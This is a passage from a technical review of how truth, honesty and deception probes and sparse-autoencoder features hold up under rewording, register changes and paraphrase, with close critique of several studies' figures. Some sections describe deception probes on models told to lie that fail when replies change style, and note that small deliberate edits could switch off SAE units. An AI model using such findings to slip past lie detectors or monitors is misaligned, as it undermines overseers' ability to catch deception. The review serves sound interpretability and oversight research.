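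The rewording test may have changed more than the wording, because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and the adapters may have had a different configuration from those in the main experiment. In one of the study's controls, a probe could separate two adapters trained on random data unrelated to honesty with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, so every adapter seems to leave its own mark on the activations. If the honesty direction came from one pair of adapters and the reworded questions went through another, the probe could fail regardless of the wording. The direction that separated the control adapters was almost at right angles to the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the marks are separate from honesty. But this comparison covers only the control pair's mark, and the honest and dishonest adapters would have marks of their own.

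No model's scores differ by more than 0.02 across the three kinds of rewording, even though swapping a few words usually changes a sentence less than restructuring it. A cause common to all three tests would explain this better than sensitivity to wording.

Zolfaghari does not report the probe's score on the same 106 questions in their original wording, with the same adapters. A score near 1.0 would suggest that the rewording caused the drop, and a score near 0.55 would suggest that the adapters did. It is also unclear what the questions were held out from. Zolfaghari lists 800 training samples for three of the models, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so those models had probably seen most of the 106 in fine-tuning unless the later adapters used fewer samples. The experiment therefore does not establish that the probe is tied to phrasing or that it recognises memorised questions.

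### Five versions of the same answer

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of probe. They gave an unmodified model a TruthfulQA question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, and trained the probe on the activations at the last token. Across 11 models, its AUC on unseen questions was between 0.80 and 0.97.

The rewording test used Qwen2-7B and five versions of each of the 1,634 answers. One version was the original, and the others began with "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,". The activations were projected onto a few directions that vary with correctness. Along these directions, the variance between answers was 4,223.64, which is 17.40 times the variance between versions of the same answer (242.80).

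Cho and colleagues say that style accounts for 5.4% of the variance and give the calculation as 1/17.40. That is actually 5.7%. The 5.4% comes from dividing 242.80 by the sum of the two variances. The slip is harmless, but a larger uncertainty lies behind it. They call 17.40 an F-ratio, which is normally a ratio of mean squares, meaning sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. With 1,634 answers in five versions each, there are 1,633 degrees of freedom between answers and 6,536 within them. If the published variances are mean squares of this kind, then

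style share = (242.80 × 6,536) ÷ (242.80 × 6,536 + 4,223.64 × 1,633) ≈ 0.19

Style may account for about 5% of the variance or about 19%, depending on what the two figures represent. Correctness does not account for all of the rest, since answers to different questions also differ in topic and length.

The probe was trained on original answers and reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. Elsewhere in Cho and colleagues' paper, probes on this model score between 0.91 and 0.94 on unseen questions without any rewording, so the opening phrases did not measurably lower the AUC. The 7.2% degradation they report is relative to 0.998, the probe's score on the answers used to train it.

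Adding a phrase such as "Simply put" is also a very mild surface change. A lexical baseline that adds up a fixed weight for every word might give the Canberra answer 1.5 and the Sydney answer −0.5. Adding "Simply put" shifts both scores by the same amount, perhaps to 1.8 and −0.2, and the correct answer still ranks first. The baseline's AUC within any one template therefore cannot change, so a classifier that uses only words would pass this test perfectly.

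The test is even milder because the probe reads the last token, which an added opening phrase doesn't change. Rewriting "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would move the reading from "Canberra" to "Australia", which is also the last word of the false version of the reworded sentence. The experiment shows that a few stock openings don't affect the probe, but not whether rewriting the sentence would.

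### Medical questions in four registers

A much stronger rewording test comes from medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. In shorthand, a question about the causes of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" The prompt had to include an example of a wrong answer left wrong, because otherwise the rewriter quietly corrected the medicine and so changed the content. ("How to design and report a check" deals with checking rewrites.)

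Mishra and colleagues ended every prompt with the same question, which asked whether the answer was medically correct, and read the activations at the end of it. They trained the probe on 400 facts in textbook prose and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers. The scores below are averages over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a high value means unusual wording.

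| Register | Perplexity | AUC | Drop from textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.775 | – |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Slang | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.144 |

Mishra and colleagues report an average drop of 0.095, although the figures in the table average 0.090. They call the truth direction largely robust to register. That is generous, because the probe started only 0.275 above chance and lost about half of that margin on clinical notes.

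They compared the change in register with changes in medical specialty and corpus. When they trained on seven specialties and tested on eight others, all in textbook prose, the AUC fell by 0.031. When they applied the MedQA probe to two other sets of exam questions, its AUC fell by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. By these figures, a change of specialty lowers AUC the least, a change of register lowers it more, and a change of corpus lowers it the most.

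How a change of register compares with a change of corpus depends on how one picks the layer. For the register figures, Mishra and colleagues used the layer that scored best on each register's own test examples, which nobody could know in advance. For the corpus figures, they used the layer that scored best on MedQA textbook prose. When they applied this stricter rule to register as well, the average drop rose to 0.160. With the same rule for both, rewriting the same questions causes a larger drop than moving to MMLU and a smaller one than moving to MedMCQA.

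Format alone does not explain the MedMCQA result. When Claude rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA and left the answers unchanged, the AUC barely changed (from 0.561 to 0.559). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers write wrong answers, though they reach this view by elimination.

Part of the register drop comes from training on a single register. A probe trained on an equal mix of all four gained an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook registers and lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. On 84 questions that patients had posted themselves, the textbook probe did reasonably well for the two larger models (0.695 and 0.680) but worse for the two smaller ones (0.606 and 0.542). These scores show that some signal survives in human writing, but they don't isolate the effect of register, because the questions differ from MedQA in more than style.

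### Style instructions and the choice of layer

The layer matters even more in a test where the model itself writes in the new style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put factual questions to four sizes of Gemma 3, with a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. A probe on the last token of the reply separated the two conditions with an AUC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot, a child and a formal academic.

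The average AUC across the styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes the largest model's low score to how faithfully it follows style instructions, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. A new probe, trained on neutral answers plus four of the styles, scored 0.983 on the remaining four for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. Kumar concludes that the first probe failed because its training data was too narrow, and that training on varied data fixes the problem.

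However, the 0.485 comes from layer 27 of the 27B model, and the 0.983 comes from layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on neutral answers scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so style training added 0.062 there. For childlike answers, the neutral probe scored 0.441 at layer 27 and 1.000 at layer 34. Kumar picked layer 34 while training on the varied styles, so styled answers may have helped to find it. Still, most of the apparent improvement comes from changing layers, and the drop to chance applies to layer 27 rather than the whole model.

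This probe also depends little on whether the answer is true. When told to lie, the models still gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases. The probe detected those replies about as well as real lies, with AUCs for the 27B model of 0.998 on the correct answers and 1.000 on the lies. Its signal therefore follows the instruction to deceive, whether or not the answer is false. ("Separating content from form when the two occur together" covers this kind of confusion.) Word choice doesn't explain the signal, at least on neutral answers, where a lexical baseline for the 27B model scored about 0.48.

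### Retraining the probe on altered text

When a fixed probe fails on reworded text, the model may still separate true from false along some other direction, as with the masked tickers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing new probes on the altered text. If a new probe also does badly, the failure cannot be due to the old probe's training data.

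They used ten models, four sets of true and false statements or answers, and several kinds of edit:

- between one and five typing errors
- a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- reversed clause order, in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which reverses the truth of each statement

Haller and colleagues plotted the probe's AUC for each version against the average perplexity of the text and fitted a line. On simple statements, the AUC of the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. On a set of exam questions, it fell about as steeply for the questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. They conclude that a model's knowledge of what is true depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data.

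The decline varied widely between models. With a nonlinear probe on the simple statements, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 ± 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's slope was also within about one standard error of zero on the other three datasets. These slopes are hard to interpret because Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one is −5.30. With a single predictor, a slope cannot go below −1 if both variables are standardised.

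A flat slope may mean that a probe is at chance on every version, not that it is robust to rewording. With a linear probe, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 ± 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe at chance would produce the same result, just as the constant feature passes every invariance test. Haller and colleagues recognise this problem in another model, Llama 3.2 1B, which they left out of their comparison of model sizes because its probe started at only 0.59.

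Some of the edits may also have changed the content. A typing error that turns 1945 into 1946 makes a true statement false, and a translation can get a fact wrong. Translation lowered the AUC much more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict, which might reflect such errors or a real difference between languages. Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer on the original text and used the same layer for the altered text. Given Kumar's result, it is worth checking whether another layer still separates the altered statements.

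### Truth, belief and negation

Negation was the exception and barely affected the AUC of the new probes. By contrast, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that an existing truth probe did not generalise even to negated versions of its own training statements. They also argued on conceptual grounds, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises it, that probes of this kind are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

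A truth probe's training labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a belief probe should score that statement high, but a truth probe's training counts a high score as an error. The labels also correlate with other properties that accompany truth, such as being widely accepted or sounding like an encyclopaedia. Haller and colleagues accept the distinction between truth and belief, and state that by "true" they mean true of the world, not in line with hidden beliefs.

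Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA by asking it whether an answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had an AUC of 0.477, while a classifier on the model's activations scored 0.929. On three ordinary datasets, the two methods did about equally well. The model may represent the right answer on TruthfulQA while asserting the wrong one. Alternatively, correct answers in TruthfulQA may share some other trait that the classifier detects, such as denying a popular claim more often. Adding "Simply put" cannot distinguish these explanations, because it leaves the trait in place.

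Haller and colleagues reply to the empirical objection that, because a new probe works on negated text, the weakness lies in the trained probe and not in the model's representations. The new probe's success shows that truth can be decoded from the representations of negated text, but a single feature need not track truth in both plain and negated statements. Suppose a feature is high whenever a sentence pairs Australia with Canberra, with or without a "not". A probe trained on plain statements gives the feature a positive weight and fails on negated ones. A new probe trained on negated statements gives it a negative weight and does as well on them as the first probe did on plain ones. The feature still tracks only the familiar pairing and does not distinguish a true sentence from its negation.

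Another reply is that representing truth takes more than one direction. Mishra and colleagues found that their probe tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. As a possible remedy, they cite Bürger and colleagues, who found a two-dimensional truth subspace that also works for negated sentences.

Answering the conceptual objection requires evidence about behaviour, because a belief should influence what the model says. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction while it answered questions, and its error rate went from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other. Random directions had almost no effect. So the probe's direction influences the answers, but most of the errors remained, and a direction that only made the model more cautious might have the same effect. Zolfaghari's steering experiment was inconclusive because steering strong enough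 to have an effect often made the output repetitive and nonsensical.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four studies that kept a probe fixed while the text changed. The study by Haller and colleagues is not included because they retrained their probe.

| Study | What the probe separates | Surface change | Original AUC | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari | Two fine-tuned copies of a model | Reworded questions | 0.9997 or more | 0.52–0.59 |
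| Cho and colleagues | Correct and incorrect answers | Added opening phrase | 0.91–0.94 | 0.926 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Correct and incorrect answers | New register throughout | 0.775 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Kumar, 27B, layer 27 | Instructions to be honest or to lie | Reply in one of eight styles | 0.993 | 0.485 |
| Kumar, 27B, layer 34 | Instructions to be honest or to lie | Reply in one of four styles | 1.000 | 0.921 |

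Zolfaghari's probe can succeed by detecting which adapter is running, whereas the probe from Cho and colleagues is applied to only one model and has to rely on the answer. That difference in the models, together with the possible change of adapters, could explain most of the apparent contradiction between their results on rewording.

Some of the remaining variation depends on how much the surface text changes. Adding a stock opening leaves the answer's wording unchanged and doesn't lower the probe's score. In the medical study, a full rewrite lowers the score by 0.05 to 0.14, or by more when the layer is chosen in advance.

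Training data also matter, since a probe that is stable within one dataset can still fail on others. The TruthfulQA probes of Cho and colleagues averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. Training on varied registers and styles also raised scores by about 0.06 in both the medical study and Kumar's.

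Model size does not explain the differences in robustness well. The largest model did worst in Kumar's first test and had the steepest decline in most comparisons by Haller and colleagues, but Mishra and colleagues found no clear pattern with size. Kumar's results at two layers also show that the same model can look fragile or robust depending on which layer is probed.

A direct test would take the correct and incorrect answers that Cho and colleagues used, apply Zolfaghari's three kinds of rewording to both questions and answers, and run everything through one unmodified model. If all inputs ended in the same token, the layer were fixed beforehand and the original wording were scored on the same questions, any drop in the probe's score would be due to the rewording. The medical results suggest that the drop would fall between the two published extremes.

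## Sparse-autoencoder features under paraphrase

Researchers can count a truth probe's mistakes because it comes with a list of statements labeled true or false. An SAE feature has no such list, so researchers guess its label from the texts that activate it most strongly. Those texts don't show which other texts fit the label but fail to activate the feature.

In a hypothetical collection, 100 texts describe a portfolio with a large unrealised loss. One feature fires on all 100, while another fires on the 30 that use a table and stays at zero on the 70 written as prose. The 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly all describe losses, so both features get the label "large unrealised loss". Both have perfect precision because they fire only on texts that describe such a loss, but the second has a recall of only 0.3. Paraphrasing the table as a sentence would switch the second feature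 off.

### Estimating what a feature misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate something close to recall without a full list of the texts on which a feature ought to fire. They call the result feature sensitivity. For each feature, they do the following:

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the language model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activations. Cut each passage down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
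2. Mark the activating tokens and show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini. Ask it for new passages that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
3. Run ten new passages through the language model and the SAE.
4. Take the share of new passages on which the feature fires. If it fires on seven of the ten, its sensitivity is 0.7.

GPT-4.1-mini works from examples and never receives the feature's label, which avoids an ambiguity in interpreting failures. If a feature labelled "fruit" did not activate on a passage about pears, the feature might have missed a fruit, or it might concern only melons and have too broad a label. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

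The main test used an SAE with about a million units, taken from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. To be kept, a feature needed at least 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened passages had to activate it.

Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with automated interpretability, a score for how well a feature's description predicts where it fires. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, although 82 is only about 6% of the group. The share among all features could be much higher, because the filters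 removed nearly four-fifths of the sample, including every feature that often stopped firing when its passages lost context.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, annotators rated 102 passages without knowing their sources: 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, 24 real activating passages, and 16 passages written for some other feature. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated. With 24 real passages, a single rating changes the 83% figure by four points, but poor imitation isn't the main cause of the low scores.

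Some failures occur because too little context comes before the word that should activate the feature. In about 30% of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before that word, and failures were more common in these passages. Tian and colleagues suspect this cause in three of the eight features that had high interpretability scores but a sensitivity of exactly zero.

### What a high sensitivity leaves open

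The new passages are not paraphrases, because the instructions tell GPT-4.1-mini to preserve every consistent trait of the examples, including any consistent wording. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on the word "resource" in program code, in a question about Java folders and in a remark about server checks. All the new passages they reprint for this feature also contain "resource". A feature that detects only this word would therefore get a perfect score, and so would a feature that fires on every text.

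A low sensitivity therefore counts against a label, but a high one does not show that the feature tracks content.

### Wider SAEs miss more

Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 units to between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. At a given width, SAEs with more active units per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

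They report the same decline with width for seven types of smaller SAE. But they also report an average of about 0.98 after filtering at every width from 4,000 to 65,000, so any decline across these widths must be slight.

One possible reason for the misses is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in work that Tian and colleagues cite. Training rewards an SAE for activating few units. If it has one unit for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate only the algebra unit on algebra texts, leaving the mathematics unit at zero even though those texts are about mathematics.

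Absorption could make the result of a ticker swap misleading. Suppose a wide SAE has one unit for large losses and another for large losses at oil companies. On the XOM portfolio, only the oil unit fires. When KO replaces XOM, the general loss unit fires instead. The general unit would appear to depend on the company's name, even though the language model's own representation of the loss might be the same in both versions.

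### A unit that falls just below the cut

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use actual paraphrases. They measure how often each unit that is active on a text stays active after GPT-4o rewrites the text with the same meaning. They also call this sensitivity, but it is closer to a surface effect than Tian and colleagues' measure.

They attribute the losses to how TopK SAEs work. These SAEs keep only the k units with the highest scores, so a unit can drop to zero because other units' scores have risen slightly.

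One of the texts begins "Ad blockers are often painted as the enemy of online publishers". GPT-4o paraphrased this as "ad blockers are frequently seen as adversaries by online publishers". The SAE had 12,288 units, and TopK kept the 128 with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. On the original text, one unit ranked 128th, with a score 0.018 above the cutoff. On the paraphrase it ranked 134th, so TopK set it to zero.

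The paper gives the ranks and the margin but not the scores themselves. With invented scores, the calculation could look like this:

| | Original text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's score | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Its rank | 128 | 134 |
| Lowest score that survives the cut | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| The unit's value after the cut | 0.500 | 0 |

The score falls by 1%, while the value that a researcher would read from the SAE falls by 100%.

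However, the real unit may never have been active. Huang and colleagues warn that units in the last few places often score zero or below, and ReLU would have set those units to zero on the original text as well. Their list of examples shows only which units left the top 128.

It is also the smallest drop they report. Other units in the list dropped to ranks 155, 205 and 223, and the median rank in an audit of 49 such cases was 158. Even a drop of 30 places doesn't necessarily mean a large change in score, because scores near the cut are close together. By the paper's figures, the 16 places just above the cut span about 0.16, while the strongest units score between 4 and 62 above it.

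### How well the margin explains the losses

If the explanation is right, units just above the cut should drop out most often, and they did. Units less than 0.156 above the cut left the top 128 on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 20.3% for units between 1.31 and 2.1 above it and 0.6% for those more than 4.47 above it.

These percentages probably overstate how well the margin predicts the loss of an active unit. They cover 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every unit in the top 128, whether or not ReLU set it to zero. They would imply an AUC of about 0.90 for predicting from the margin which units drop out. Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.728 for this layer, possibly calculated only on active units, and between 0.747 and 0.850 for six other layers.

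The margin also matters in SAEs that don't rank their units. Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each unit its own fixed threshold. In one of them, 61.8% of the active units closest to their thresholds dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above their thresholds. For any SAE with a cut-off, it therefore helps to record a unit's score before the cut-off as well as its value afterwards. If the score barely changes while the value goes to zero, the language model's activations have hardly moved along the direction the unit measures.

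Reading a score before the cutoff has a drawback, because every unit then has a value on every text, even those on which it would normally be inactive. The content effect needs measuring on the same scale.

### Is the cause k or width?

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with three widths and three values of k on one layer of GPT-2 small. They looked mainly at rare units, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The second column below averages over the three widths. The last column shows how often the 128th and 129th scores (or the equivalent pair for a smaller k) were less than 0.01 apart.

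| k | Sensitivity of rare units | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAE to the widest. A larger k also reduced reconstruction error, so choosing k by that error alone would have selected the setting in which rare units were least stable.

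Tian and colleagues found the opposite on both counts, with sensitivity falling as width increased and rising slightly with the number of active units. Both studies could be right, because they differ in many ways. Tian and colleagues tested much wider SAEs, and their features could be far rarer, since a feature needed only 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens. Most of their evidence also comes from SAEs with fixed thresholds, where a larger number of active units does not mean more competition among units to be active.

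The readings also differ because Huang and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens in a text and give the SAE that average, although the SAE learned to encode single tokens. A unit that fires strongly on one word may be weak in the average, so averaging may create thin margins that a token-by-token reading would not have.

One of their checks supports the role of width. When they quadrupled the width for Gemma 2 9B and kept k at 64, rare-unit sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647. Crowding at the cut stayed nearly the same (18.5% and 18.6%), so it cannot explain the decline.

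The absolute numbers are also uncertain. The paper gives the rare-unit sensitivity of its main SAEs as 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another. Both tables list the same reconstruction error and number of training runs, and the second reportedly uses the same evaluation procedure. The two sensitivities differ by twice the drop from 0.650 to 0.585 that the paper reports when width and k increase together.

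### Training units to keep their rank

As a repair, Huang and colleagues add a penalty to the SAE's training. They run an original text and its paraphrase through the encoder and, for every unit active on the original, compute

penalty = max(0, γ − (a − B))

Here a is the unit's score on the paraphrase, B is a smoothed average of the scores of the eight units just below the cut, and γ is a target margin of 0.01. If B is 0.48 and the unit scores 0.50, the penalty is zero. If the unit scores 0.47, the penalty is 0.02, and training pushes the unit's score up and its competitors' scores down. The training loss averages the penalty over the active units, multiplies it by a small weight, and adds it to the usual reconstruction error.

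The repair raised rare-unit sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on 856 other texts. Reconstruction error barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.888). A simpler penalty, designed to widen the gap at the cut on every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered the sensitivity. The repair added little on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

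A unit can also stay active on more paraphrases simply by staying active on more texts of any kind. Huang and colleagues checked this by pairing each original with a paraphrase of a different text:

| Share of active rare units that stay active | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| On a paraphrase of the same text | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| On a paraphrase of a different text | 0.452 | 0.507 |
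| Difference | 0.238 | 0.248 |

The repair raised the share for true paraphrases by 6.5 points and the share for unrelated texts by 5.5, so the units distinguish the two only slightly better than before. This is a milder form of the constant-feature problem, since a unit that is always on would score 1 in both rows. Even before the repair, nearly half of the units active on a text stayed active on an unrelated one. At least in these averaged readings, those units respond to something much broader than the text's meaning.

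If an innocent paraphrase can push a unit across the cut, small edits made for that purpose presumably can too.

### SAE probes under shifted inputs

A paraphrase that switches off one unit does less harm if a classifier uses several units with related meanings. One might expect classifiers built on SAE features to be more robust to changes of form than ordinary probes. If a feature means only "living room", nothing else about the sentence should affect a classifier that relies on it.

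Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they picked the units whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples and fitted a logistic regression to those units alone. The baseline was a logistic regression on the model's raw activations. They trained both on ordinary data and tested them on eight datasets with shifted inputs:

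- Three asked whether a sentence contained a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "social security". The test sentences were in another language.
- Three asked whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician. The test data altered the form of the names or used cartoon characters instead.
- Two tested grammar and logical entailment, with more extreme versions of the original datasets.

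Logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better overall. Part of its lead may be unrelated to the shift, because the SAE probes were already slightly worse on ordinary data. When Kantamneni and colleagues let a simulated researcher choose an SAE probe whenever it did best on validation data, the average score across 113 datasets fell slightly.

Only some of these shifts are surface changes. A translated sentence keeps its content, but a cartoon character is a different person from the historical figure, so a probe that fails on the cartoon character may have learned something true about historical figures.

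The SAE unit most relevant to the "living room" probe had the automatic label "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Used alone, the unit had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on the French versions. When Kantamneni and colleagues had "living room" translated into 15 languages, the unit was most active on the English phrase and did not fire at all on the French one.

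The label therefore describes the subject of the English examples, but the unit also depends on the language. A list of top examples in English could not have revealed this. The fault lies more in the label than in the probe, because the probe was trained to recognise an English phrase, and a probe that does not respond to French still performs that task.

Such failures could occur because the probe relies on irrelevant units that happened to help on the training data, or because the relevant units themselves fail on the new inputs. To find out which, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight units for three of the tasks, asked a language model to rank them by the relevance of their labels, and removed the least relevant. Keeping only the most relevant unit raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task, while the politician task needed all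 eight units. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so the main problem was that relevant units failed on the shifted data.

The ranking also shows that the labels helped little. The unit ranked last for "living room" had a label about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, but its AUC on the French sentences was 0.65, slightly higher than the living-room unit's.

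### Answerable questions

The living-room unit's dependence on language was easy to find because the unit concerned a phrase. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They trained probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages paired with questions they may or may not answer. Some probes used a single SAE feature and others used the raw activations.

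On new SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the ordinary probes about 90%. Heindrich and colleagues then reworded the prompt in five ways, for example by replacing "Passage" and "Question" with "Excerpt" and "Inquiry", and found that this affected neither type of probe. They did not reword the passages or questions themselves, so they tested only the wording around them.

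Results were much less even on other kinds of question:

- On another set of passages with questions, the best features did as well as the ordinary probe.
- On yes/no questions, the features did badly.
- On equations, where an unanswerable problem contains an undefined variable, both types did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20.
- On questions about a person's age, where the model has to recognise a celebrity's name, a few features did well at layer 31 and the ordinary probe did badly.

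The ordinary probes also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples they were trained on, so this study does not replicate the clear advantage Kantamneni and colleagues found for them.

Each dataset had at least one SAE feature that could detect answerability with more than 80% accuracy, but these were often not the features that had done best on SQuAD. Searching on SQuAD alone therefore missed useful features for the other tasks. Combining up to five of the SQuAD features did not improve on the best single feature.

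A cut-off cannot explain these failures, because the main results use each unit's score before the activation function. A better explanation may be that "answerable" covers several properties. The model has to find something in a passage to answer a SQuAD question, but it has to remember something the prompt does not contain to give an actor's age. A feature that responds only to the first kind of question might still deserve a label, but "the answer is in the passage" would describe it better than "answerable".

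### When style is the content

In all these tests, a change of style should not affect the feature. A detector of AI-written text, by contrast, has to respond to style, because a student's essay and a chatbot's can contain the same facts.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built from features with readable descriptions, so that someone accused of using AI can see which traits of the text counted as evidence of AI use. The method runs a document through Gemma 2 2B and SAEs at four layers, and keeps each feature's highest value in the document. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and a logistic regression combines the features whose descriptions pass a test.

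That test avoids the main weakness of top-example lists. Dugan and colleagues group the documents by how strongly they activate the feature, with a separate group for those that don't activate it. They draw examples from across these groups to write the description. A language model then receives the description and 50 documents and predicts each document's group. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual groups, and they leave out features that score below 0.7. If a feature fails to activate on half of the documents that fit its description, the predictions for those documents will be wrong and the score will fall.

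The table gives AUCs for distinguishing AI-written from human text. All the classifiers were trained on the training split of COLING, a dataset that includes text from 41 language models. The first column gives results on held-out documents from the same distribution, and the other two give results on documents from different distributions. The SAE rows use only features that passed the test.

| Classifier | Same distribution | COLING test set | RAID |
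|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE features of the original model | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| The same, with SAEs trained further on these texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned model performs best on familiar data but loses much of its lead on other data. Features from the original model generalize better, at least after the SAEs are trained further. Features from the fine-tuned model also generalize poorly, so using an SAE does not by itself explain the advantage.

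These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the two studies compared SAE features with different baselines. Here, SAE features beat a network whose weights had all adapted to the training data. In the earlier study, they lost to a logistic regression on the unmodified model's activations, which the main comparison by Dugan and colleagues does not include. Taking each feature's highest value over a whole document, instead of its value at the last token, also helps. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share was only 8.7% against a baseline that also used every token.

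To check the label of a style feature, a researcher has to swap the roles of the two kinds of edit. Rewriting an AI-written paragraph about volcanoes as one about taxation, in the same style, now counts as the surface change, and having a person retell the volcano paragraph in her own way counts as the content change.

It is hard to make this kind of content change without changing other things. If a feature is labelled "ends a paragraph with a general moral", for example, asking a language model to remove the moral may also change the sentence lengths, vocabulary and punctuation. The researcher should record how far the targeted feature and all the other features move, dividing each change by that feature's usual spread so that strong features don't dominate. If the targeted feature falls from 5 to 0 and the others barely change, the edit has isolated the trait. But if hundreds of others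 also move, a drop in the detector's output is only weak evidence that the detector responds to the moral.

Some aspects of a text's form are irrelevant even to a detector of style. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic label described statistical data and measurements, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. The unit had picked up this difference, which probably came from how the files were prepared. Deleting the final character of every text would have been enough to test whether the unit depended on it.

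## Separating content from form when the two occur together

The unit that fired on full stops looked like a detector of AI-written text because authorship and punctuation were correlated in that dataset. When two properties coincide in every training text, the labels fit both equally well, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them. To find out which property a probe has learned, a researcher needs texts in which one property appears without the other.

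### The two-by-two design

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect large losses, but all her loss-making portfolios are tables and all her profitable ones are lists. Crossing two values of content with two of form gives four kinds of prompt:

| | Table | List |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss | training, labelled "loss" | test |
| Large gain | test | training, labelled "gain" |

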